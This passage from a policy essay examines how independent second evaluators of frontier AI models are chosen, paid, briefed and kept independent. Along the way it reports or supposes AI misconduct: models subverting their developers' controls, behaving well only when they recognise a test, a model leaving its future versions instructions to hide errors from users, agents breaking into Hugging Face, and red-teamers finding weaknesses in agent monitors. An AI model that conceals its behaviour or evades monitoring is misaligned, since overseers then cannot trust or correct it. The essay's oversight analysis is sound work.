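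Under the policy, reviewers assess what METR assessed in its pilots, including whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, how to reduce the risk, and whether the redactions are justified. Anthropic redacts their copy only as the law requires or as needed to protect its legal rights. It expects to spend "some time" answering their questions, but does not promise staff interviews, an assurance checklist or access to the underlying data. METR's corrections came mostly from such questions, so a reviewer with the full report but few answers might find much less.

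The timetable is also tight. Anthropic will ask reviewers for public comments within 30 days. METR's first review took 69 days from receiving the draft to publication. Its second took 21 days. Its third covered only one section of a report but took 52 days to reach the version METR submitted for publication. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, so both bodies could consider it before the outside comments arrive. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before they do so, and may require this later.

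Anthropic published its next major risk report in August 2026 without an outside review requested by the Trust. Mowshowitz reports that the Trust had the power to request one, and thinks it should do so next time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* lists outside review first among the things that could settle the report's open questions. The report did include a review by Claude, which had access to internal material, but Claude is not an independent second evaluator because it is Anthropic's own model.

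The report also showed the importance of how Anthropic interprets its own thresholds. According to The Next Web, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's November estimate put progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the previous year's pace. These figures are close enough that the choice of measure can determine whether an outside review is compulsory. METR's estimate does not prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the policy uses a broader measure of progress and a different baseline, and requires that AI plausibly caused the acceleration.

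## Who should choose the second evaluator, and from whom?

Under its current policy, Anthropic selects its own outside reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. OpenAI picked the four groups it is letting in. A developer that picks its own evaluator can choose a lenient one without asking for leniency, and an evaluator who hopes to be picked again has a reason to be lenient. Someone else could choose, but few evaluators are competent to assess a frontier model, and most of them already have ties to the companies.

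### Independence in parts

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in one way and dependent on it in another, so it helps to ask about each kind of tie separately:

- Money: who pays the evaluator, how much of its income comes from this developer, and can the findings affect the payment?
- Ownership: does the developer or one of its competitors own part of the evaluator, or do the evaluator's staff own shares in either?
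- Other business: does the evaluator sell the developer anything else, or earn money from the developer's products?
- Personal ties: do the people doing the work have relatives, close friends or recent colleagues at the developer?
- Future employment: is anyone on the team hoping to work for the developer, or already discussing a job?
- Future access: does the evaluator need the developer's goodwill to see the next model?

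An evaluator can answer the first five questions with facts that outsiders can check. The sixth applies to almost every evaluator. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that because developers take part voluntarily, evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to later models. Evaluators that refuse all payment still face this pressure.

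IEEE 1012, an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers standard for checking safety-critical software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Checkers have technical independence if they took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They have managerial independence if a separate organisation runs the check, decides what to examine and how, and reports the findings without needing the developers' approval. They have financial independence if the developers don't control the budget and so can't stop the check by cutting it.

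By these definitions, METR's two 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fell short on managerial independence, because Anthropic could have vetoed their publication. Apollo may fall short on technical independence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their safeguards, work that builds on the two organisations' earlier joint research on scheming.

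In IEEE 1012, "embedded" verification means checking by the developer's own staff, and it is the least independent arrangement in the standard. The term has a different meaning in AI.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency, calls for a more independent assessor when the danger is greater. Its four safety integrity levels specify how reliable a safety function must be. At level 1, the assessor can be a separate person in the same department, while at level 4 the assessor should come from a separate organisation. At levels 2 and 3, the required independence depends partly on how complex and novel the design is and how much experience the company has with similar ones. Frontier models are complex and novel, and their worst failures could be severe, so the same reasoning would call for a separate organisation.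 Under the standard, though, the company can still choose and pay that organisation.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on choosing and paying evaluators comes from factory pollution in India. In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an accredited private auditor. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test a different system. They studied 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under the new rules:

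1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. A second team returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the second team's.

The other 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Those auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were making up numbers to satisfy a client.

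Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, where the factory had no say in whether they got the work. The difference therefore can't be explained only by the old system attracting dishonest firms.

The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. This was a modest change on average, and most of it came from the worst polluters. It matters because an honest audit doesn't help anyone if nothing happens afterwards. Gujarat's regulator could order a factory to close, so a truthful report could have serious consequences.

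The experiment tested random assignment, central payment and re-checks only together, so it doesn't establish whether random assignment would have worked if the factories had still paid, or whether re-checks alone would have been enough. The extra pay for accuracy started a year after the rest, which gives some indication of its separate effect, but by then auditors also had a year's experience of the new system.

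Two of these changes would be easy to copy in AI. Anyone with a list of evaluators can pick one at random, and a central fund can pay an AI evaluator as easily as a pollution auditor. The re-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, the second team could measure the same chimney again to check whether the first reading was right, but a team that re-checks an AI evaluation may get a different score because it used a different harness. The team could still repeat a sample of the runs with identical settings and read the transcripts, which would expose invented or careless results but not a poor choice of tests.

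### Standards for AI evaluators

Evaluators have written most of the current rules themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations whose founding members included METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies AI behaviour. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the lab founded and chairs the Forum. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for independent evaluations. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and says it has adopted the standard for its own assessments.

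AEF-1 prohibits the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and from making payment depend on the results. It requires the evaluator to disclose other potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, makes stricter demands. It had more than 100 signatories at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and later more than 200. Under its conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations they embed, or have other significant business with them. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. The letter also calls for protection against lawsuits and other retaliation, and for funding that continues after an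 unflattering report. The remaining conditions concern access and publication.

*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026, between AEF-1 and the letter, and makes the most detailed proposals of the three. Brundage works at AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing that belongs to the Forum, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. They want "cooling-off" periods for people who move between developers and auditors, a public register of auditors' ties, and a strict separation between auditing and consulting. They also say the lead auditor should own no shares in the audited company and the rest of the team should disclose theirs.

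| | AEF-1 | Open letter | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the developer | Allowed if it doesn't depend on the results | Allowed if it doesn't depend on the results | Allowed for now, but no client should provide a large share of income |
| Ownership | No control by the developer under evaluation | No ownership or governance by frontier AI companies | No shares for lead auditors |
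| Other business with the developer | Disclosure of conflicts | None that is significant | Strict separation from auditing |
| Staff who recently worked for the developer | No specific question | No specific rule | Cooling-off period |

The limit on income from a single client would be hard to meet. In other fields the benchmark is usually 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from each and exceed both benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could earn part of their income from other work.

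Brundage and colleagues also doubt that banning payment by results is enough, since an auditor who is sure of this year's fee may still worry about next year's. They list other possible funding sources, such as insurers, an industry-wide levy, a fund run by a regulator, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well any of these funding arrangements works and recommend none, asking instead for urgent research and progress by the end of 2026.

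All three leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. The open letter tells companies what kind of organisation to embed, which assumes they will do the choosing. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, but its remedies are mostly standard contracts and new ways of paying auditors.

### Accenture, METR and the groups inside OpenAI

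On the day the open letter appeared, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said that the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

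Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a damaging report about Claude could hurt its sales. This arrangement does not seem to meet the letter's condition on other significant business. Under AEF-1, it could be acceptable if Accenture disclosed it.

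Choosing Accenture still has some advantages. Spread evenly over five years, Anthropic's share of the investment comes to $200 million a year, more than twice the £66 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the yearly funding of the UK AI Security Institute. Few existing nonprofits could absorb that much money quickly. A large consulting company can hire and train people on a scale that they can't, and it depends on Anthropic for a much smaller share of its income than a small evaluator would. Its evaluators may therefore be under less pressure than the partnership suggests, but outsiders can't confirm that.

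METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to use its own funds for its work inside Anthropic. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's statement doesn't fully address his objection because it doesn't rule out money from Anthropic's investors.

Transluce also refuses payment for its pilot with OpenAI. Its staff were due to spend six weeks on site from early December 2026, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace. It also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests, and Transluce will publish its requests and which of them OpenAI refused.

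Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much to show it next time. Disclosing the plan lets readers take that into account, but Transluce still has an incentive to be lenient.

OpenAI must also approve each staff member Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company is entitled to check who handles its unreleased models, and an evaluator with a stake in a competitor could do real harm. But the same power would let OpenAI reject a particularly critical researcher and cite security as the reason. Transluce can take disagreements over the pilot's conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's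 board, or go directly to the committee. It can therefore contest a rejection, as long as it knows why OpenAI rejected the person.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, already had ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI when it went to work inside OpenAI. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire turned the offer down. Goodfire might want to please either company, or neither. These ties would matter most if someone later presented its findings as an independent check.

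### Bak-Coleman's critique

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, attacked the whole arrangement in two blog posts in late 2026. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's twelve members are too close to the industry to call themselves independent, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund evaluators, and people move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would feel if investors in oil companies had funded those companies' inspectors.

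Bak-Coleman judges METR by its own policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. His map of the connections is admittedly incomplete, and he made it with a lot of help from AI. The general pattern isn't in much doubt, but it's unclear how it affects the evaluations. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a mild report, while a donor who became rich from AI and fears it might prefer an alarming one. Bak-Coleman's point still holds, because he is asking whether the public can trust the evaluators, and a reader who can't tell which kind of report a donor would prefer has no particular reason to trust the result.

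Some people involved in the Forum's work responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which he then reviewed in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He says the standard runs to about 19 pages but ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. His most convincing example is a checklist question about whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

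METR's AEF-1 checklists have left out some ties between its staff and the companies it assessed. During the November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. AEF-1's question didn't require METR to disclose the talks, but METR told readers about them, and Bak-Coleman relies on METR's disclosures. In another case, a former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist omits his earlier job.

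Bak-Coleman also objects to how AEF-1 deals with competitors. It forbids a company from controlling its own evaluator, but Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaking that rule. The evaluator would only have to disclose Anthropic's shares. He also criticises how the standard treats relatives, future access and donors' investments.

Medical and scientific bodies have had rules for most of these cases for years. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines may discuss but not vote on a recommendation if they have ties to a company it affects, including a competitor.

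The small size of the field, which evaluators might cite against strict rules, is a fair reason to let a former OpenAI employee take part in an evaluation of OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues make room for such people by suggesting narrow technical roles instead of the lead. But the field's size doesn't justify leaving the earlier job off a form, because a 48-month disclosure rule wouldn't exclude anybody and would take each evaluator a few minutes to follow.

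### Who could make the choice

The developer knows its model best and may be the best judge of which skills an evaluation needs. An evaluator it invites is also more likely to get real cooperation than one it resents. But the developer doesn't need the final say for the evaluation to have these advantages. It could describe the skills it thinks are necessary and let someone else find people who have them.

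Having a board committee choose the evaluator is the smallest step away from letting managers choose. Since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US listed company's audit committee, rather than the managers whose accounts are being audited, has appointed the auditor. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which already receives the full version of Transluce's findings, could choose evaluators in the same way instead of only hearing their complaints. However, board members usually share responsibility for the company's success and often rely on its managers for technical advice. A committee also adds little if it only approves names from the managers' shortlist, because the managers have already left out anyone they dislike.

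A regulator could choose instead, as England's does for second opinions on psychiatric treatment. The developer could then no longer give the work as a favour, and the regulator could require it to cooperate. But a government has its own interests, since it may buy the developer's products or want its country's companies to stay ahead. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. A regulator also needs experts who can judge the evaluators, and government institutes differ widely in size. The UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart has far fewer resources.

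The Gujarat experiment supports drawing the second evaluator at random from an accredited pool. Under a random draw, no evaluator can win its next job by writing a lenient report. Even if only three evaluators qualified, each would get about a third of the work whether or not the last developer liked its report.

The small pool of evaluators causes other problems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. Unless Apollo has grown a lot since then, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are about a third of its staff. Evaluators also specialise. Apollo mainly studies deception and SecureBio biological risk, so a draw among all accredited evaluators could easily assign a deception expert to judge a virology test. A separate draw for each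 kind of risk might have only two or three candidates, all of whom had already worked with the developer.

One way around this is to draw only the lead evaluator at random and let it hire specialists as subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting where no single organisation has all the necessary skills. The lead would be responsible for the conclusions and would disclose any ties the specialists had. A developer could still gain influence through a specialist it liked, but the specialist would no longer owe the job to the developer.

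Random selection also can't remove the blind spots that evaluators share if they all trained at the same few organisations and depend on the same donors. An accreditation body could widen the pool by admitting security companies, universities and safety engineers from other industries, and training them in the parts of AI evaluation they don't know. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends building such institutions before the first disaster and models them on the TÜV, the German inspection bodies that grew out of steam boiler inspection.

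A draw also works only if the developer has to give access to whichever evaluator is drawn. The law required Gujarat's factories to have an audit. Without a similar obligation, a developer that dislikes the evaluator drawn can find reasons to delay. A voluntary scheme could reduce this problem if developers agreed to it in advance, paid into the fund before the draw, and knew that the organiser would publish any refusal.

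### Suggestions and vetoes by the first assessor

The first assessor, whether the developer or an outside group, often knows who is competent. Scientific journals face the same question when authors suggest reviewers for their papers. In 2006, Schroter and colleagues compared such reviewers with ones that editors chose at ten biomedical journals. The two groups wrote reviews of similar quality, but the reviewers suggested by authors were more likely to recommend publication. Similarly, evaluators suggested by a developer might do careful work but reach conclusions more favorable to the developer. Whoever chooses the second evaluator could add the developer's suggestions to the pool, as long as the developer couldn't tell whether one of them would be chosen.

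If an outside group made the first assessment, its suggestions for a second evaluator need the same care. Bak-Coleman notes that a member of METR's board was once a founding adviser to Transluce. If METR recommended Transluce for a second opinion on METR's work, the recommendation might be sound, but readers should know about the connection.

A veto is more dangerous than a suggestion because it lets the developer remove the strictest candidates. Suppose three of the five evaluators in a pool would catch a particular danger. A random draw has a 60% chance of picking one of them. If the developer may first reject two names without giving reasons, and correctly guesses who is strict, only one of the remaining three would catch the danger, and the chance falls to 33%.

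The developer still needs a way to object, since it may have good reason to refuse someone who is funded by a competitor or has a poor record of keeping secrets. It could object in writing to whoever runs the selection, on grounds that both sides agreed beforehand. If that body accepted the objection, it would draw a replacement at random, so the developer couldn't steer the job to a favourite. The evaluator could then publish how many people the developer objected to and the grounds it gave, just as Transluce plans to publish the requests for access that OpenAI declines.

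## What should the second evaluator be asked to do?

Choosing the evaluator at random stops the developer from picking a lenient one, but whoever writes the evaluator's instructions can still make a reassuring answer more likely. In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its new model, working without human help, breaks into a typical company's network in fewer than 1 attempt in 20. The model failed in all 120 attempts the developer ran on simulated networks.

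Suppose the evaluator is asked whether the report is sound. The arithmetic is fine, since a model with a 5% success rate would have only about a 0.2% chance of failing 120 times in a row. The evaluator would then ask whether the simulated networks resemble real ones and whether the developer gave the model good tools. The verdict is about the report, and a weak report can still reach a correct conclusion. METR did more work of this kind in October and November 2026, when it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes METR's position by saying that it questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

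To answer "is this claim true?", the evaluator has to test the model. Testing can expose mistakes that no reader of the report would notice, but a true claim can still be alarming. If the claim is that the model succeeds in less than 5% of attempts, and the actual rate is just under 5%, the evaluator would have to answer yes, even though an attacker who let the model try 20 times would get in about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

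An evaluator looking for the worst plausible outcome would probably think of the 20 attempts. They might also ask how much the model helps a mediocre human hacker, which the claim leaves out. People who set out to find failures often succeed. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same to some of Anthropic's systems in March, with a similar result.

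A search for the worst outcome rarely gives anyone a reason to go ahead, because someone can always imagine something worse. Evaluators will also disagree about what is "plausible" unless their instructions give a rough probability. Finding a weakness in a monitor doesn't show how likely a model is to exploit it.

### Apollo's four claims

OpenAI's pilot with Apollo is designed to test whether particular claims are true. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, proposes that evaluators work by "verifying or falsifying" developers' safety claims, and calls the principles a minimal starting point. In May, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had described the purpose of outside evaluations a little differently, as providing "additional evidence for claims" about abilities and safeguards. That may just be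 loose wording, but an evaluator who sets out to support a claim will run different tests from one who is trying to disprove it.

A day after the principles, Apollo published four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make confidently if it is to continue safely. They appear in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) and concern "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors:

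1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

OpenAI's version, which Mowshowitz quotes from its November announcement, is weaker than Apollo's in two places. First, it claims only that strong tests "do not elicit subversion". A model that recognises the tests and behaves well in them would satisfy that claim, whereas Apollo's wording is about the model's propensity, so an evaluator would have to deal with evaluation awareness. Second, OpenAI changed "would be detected" to "would be detectable". Incriminating reasoning in a log that nobody reads would satisfy OpenAI's wording but not Apollo's. The changes may be accidental,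 but Apollo could find both of OpenAI's versions true and both of its own false on the same evidence.

The definition of subversion also matters. A model that helps someone make a weapon hasn't subverted its developer, so it could pass all four tests. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. It's less clear whether this counts as subversion, because hiding something from a user isn't obviously an attack on the developer's controls. It also happened in training, so the claim about internal use doesn't cover it, though it could be a sign that training rewarded concealment.

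The claim that a model never attempted subversion is much harder to verify than to refute, since one clear attempt refutes it. If a model attempts subversion in a fraction r of its tasks, the chance of finding no attempts in n randomly chosen records is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate the evaluator can't rule out with 95% confidence, roughly 3/n. Suppose a company's models have carried out a million tasks and the evaluator reads 3,000 records without finding an attempt. The true rate could still be 0.1%, or about 1,000 attempts. If the evaluator recognises only half of the attempts they read, there could be about 2,000. The claim about internal use therefore depends heavily on the claim about detection. Apollo plans to cover both of these and the claim about testing in one report, and training incentives in another.

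Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the evaluators at OpenAI have "very narrow scopes to their access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo may at least be able to answer a narrow question in four months, but readers may mistake four favourable answers for a verdict on OpenAI's safety in general.

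### METR's freer search

METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI is open-ended and doesn't start from a list of claims. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI had previously described outside testing as open-ended too, but each team in that work assessed a particular capability.

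METR has this freedom only within the selected run and the resources that the two sides have agreed on, so it could miss misbehaviour that appeared in a smaller run. It is also hard to know when an open-ended search is finished. If METR finds nothing, readers will need to know where it looked and for how long.

METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on METR's October proposal to assess OpenAI's monitors. The scope was still under discussion in mid-November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). The assessment overlaps with Apollo's claim about detection, and it would be useful for both groups to test the same monitors.

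A set of narrow tasks can still leave out an important area. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends covering at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment. None of the four tasks OpenAI has described is mainly about security controls and permissions, which is surprising so soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

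### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate things like how likely a borrower is to default. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that called for "effective challenge" of these models. The challengers had to be objective and informed, and look for a model's limits and hidden assumptions. They also needed an incentive to object, the skill to do it well and enough influence to get the bank to change the model. The approach spread to insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies, according to RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026).

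Three federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One of the three, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). AI evaluators can therefore borrow the idea of effective challenge, but no current US banking rule would apply it to a frontier model.

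It is worth borrowing because the challenger also pushes for changes after reaching a verdict. In the invented hacking case, a challenger would notice the assumption that an attacker gets only one attempt, work out what happens with 20, and press the developer to change the claim or the safeguards. METR had some of this influence over Anthropic's risk reports. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

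Banks can compare a model's predictions with the loans that later go bad, and so learn whether the challengers worried about the right things. AI evaluators lack this advantage because the catastrophes that concern them are rare or have never happened.

### What to put in writing

A good brief can combine these approaches, for example by having the evaluator test a specific claim and then spend some time looking beyond it. Whatever the mixture, the developer and the evaluator should settle six points before anyone runs a test:

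- What exactly is the claim, and how far does it reach? For the hacking claim, they would have to define a typical company and decide whether the attacker may start with a stolen password. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, warn that results at one level may not carry over to another, so a model that succeeds in a laboratory may fail in real use.
- Which versions of the model does it cover? Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. For a claim about training, the brief should also cover intermediate versions, the training tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs.
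- How confident must the evaluator be, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive? A claim that stands until someone disproves it is much easier to defend than one that fails until someone proves it.
- May the evaluator add dangers that the developer didn't mention? A fixed share of the time, perhaps a fifth, would stop the named claims from using up the whole budget.
- How serious must an objection be to change the verdict? Agreeing in advance on grades like METR's makes it harder for the developer to dismiss an awkward result as minor.
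- How will the evaluator report what it couldn't establish? Apollo's two reports on OpenAI will each list the questions it couldn't assess.

### A staged protocol

The brief can also specify when the second evaluator learns the first assessor's conclusions. The procedure below combines practices from other fields, and nobody has tested it on AI evaluators. The order of its steps comes from linear sequential unmasking in forensics, and the later exchange with the first assessor comes from accounting and English psychiatry.

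1. The evaluator receives the claim and the technical facts, including the model's settings, its tools, known bugs and the best elicitation methods. The developer holds back its scores, its ratings and its reasons for dismissing any danger.
2. The evaluator writes down which dangers to look for and which tests to run. After running the tests, it adds a provisional rating. It files dated copies of both records with someone outside the developer.
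3. The evaluator receives the full first assessment and questions the people who made it.
4. The evaluator runs any further tests it needs and logs each change to its records, with the reason. The final report gives both the provisional and the final rating.

Separating the technical facts from the developer's conclusions can be difficult. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its harness, which an evaluator needs at the start. It also gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims, and answers like those would need to be sorted into facts and conclusions. If training penalised the model for writing about deception, the evaluator should know before designing any tests, but it doesn't need the developer's opinion that the model is unlikely to deceive anyone until later.

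To take the invented hacking claim through the four stages, suppose the brief allows the evaluator to uphold it only if they are 95% confident that the model succeeds less than 5% of the time by each route a criminal could cheaply use.

At first the evaluator learns that the model performs better when the harness preserves its reasoning, and that one simulated login server tends to crash. It doesn't learn about the developer's 120 failed attempts. It decides to give the model 20 attempts at each of three routes: an attack from outside, an attack that starts with an employee's stolen password, and tampering with a supplier's software. The model succeeds four times with a stolen password and never by the other routes.

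If the true success rate were 5%, four or more successes in 20 attempts would occur less than 2% of the time. The evaluator therefore provisionally rates the claim false for stolen passwords. It rates the claim "unproven" for the other two routes, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time.

Then the evaluator opens the first assessment. All 120 of the developer's attempts came from outside, because the developer counted a stolen password as human help. The assessment also lists outdated software, and the evaluator discovers that one of its own test networks has a flaw that almost every company fixed years ago. Four of the password attempts used that network, and two of those four succeeded.

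| Route | Provisional rating | Final rating | Reason in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| From outside | Unproven (0 of 20) | True (0 of 140) | Added the developer's attempts after reading the records and repeating a sample |
| Stolen password | False (4 of 20) | Unproven (2 of 16) | Removed a network with an unrealistic flaw |
| Supplier's software | Unproven (0 of 20) | Unproven (0 of 20) | No change |

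If the true success rate were 5%, two or more of 16 attempts would succeed about 19% of the time, so the evaluator can no longer call the claim false for stolen passwords. The claim still fails as a whole, because the brief required proof for every cheap route. The developer could limit the claim to attacks from outside, pay for more tests or strengthen its safeguards. All these calculations treat the attempts as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence, because attempts on the same network tend to succeed or fail together.

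The developer objects that stolen passwords shouldn't count, but the evaluator can point to the brief, which covers any route a criminal could cheaply use. Without that wording, whether the most worrying result counted would have depended on an argument about definitions after both sides had seen the scores. An evaluator who had read the developer's reasoning first might have accepted it and never tested stolen passwords.

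The change from "false" to "unproven" helps the developer, so readers should be suspicious of it, but they can check whether the flaw is obsolete. They could not do this if the log recorded only that the evaluator found the developer's explanation convincing.

### What the stages cost

Running the same kinds of tests twice is expensive. Chen and colleagues report that several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate on the ExploitBench benchmark, not counting the engineers' work. In the hacking example, the evaluator used a third of its attempts on a route that the developer had already tested six times as heavily. Some repetition is useful as a check, but a better-informed evaluator might have put more of those attempts into stolen passwords, where the answer was still uncertain.

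Withholding information also gives the developer a new way to cheat, because it could label an awkward fact a "conclusion" and hand it over too late for the evaluator to follow up. To prevent this, the developer could list everything it is holding back and when the evaluator will get each item, and the evaluator could reserve perhaps a third of its time and budget for work after those items arrive. The person who sorts the documents should not belong to the team that wants to release the model.

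The stages also work best before the developer publishes anything, because once the system card is public, an evaluator will probably have read it or seen the headlines. If so, the evaluator should record what it has read, so that readers don't mistake its provisional rating for a blind one.

### When to share everything at once

An evaluator whose only task is to judge a report has to read it. A full review from the start also makes sense when nobody can realistically repeat the developer's work, as with OpenAI's retraining experiments on gpt-oss, or when most of the evidence is in the developer's records. In an emergency, such as an agent that is still attacking outside systems, holding back any relevant information would be reckless.

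Even then, the evaluator can spend an hour beforehand listing the dangers it would expect a good report to cover and the evidence it would want for each. This is far weaker than a blind test, but it takes little effort and gives the evaluator a list to compare with the developer's. A missing danger is easier to notice by comparing the lists than by reading a long, well-argued report.

### When to use two teams

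If there are two teams, one can stay blind throughout while the other has full access from the start. The informed team can go straight to the weak points in the developer's argument, and the blind team may think of dangers that the developer dismissed. The teams should not exchange results until both have filed their ratings, and someone must have the authority to investigate any disagreement.

Using two teams is worth the expense when a mistake would be hard to undo. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has released. Two teams also make sense when a result is close to a threshold that would trigger much stricter safeguards, because a small bias could then change the decision. For a routine update to a model far below any such threshold, a second team would be a poor use of scarce evaluators.

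If the informed team gives the milder rating, anchoring is only one possible explanation. The team may have learned something that justified the rating, or its members may be less cautious. Randomly assigning people to the two teams, across many models, would help distinguish these explanations.

OpenAI's four embedded groups have different tasks, so they are not two teams in this sense. Apollo and METR come closest, since subversion is one of the misaligned behaviours that METR might find. If Apollo concluded that a training run had not encouraged subversion and METR found subversion in the same run, the disagreement would be well worth OpenAI investigating. This could happen only if Apollo's agreed list of models included one from the run that METR is examining.

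## What should the second evaluator be shown?

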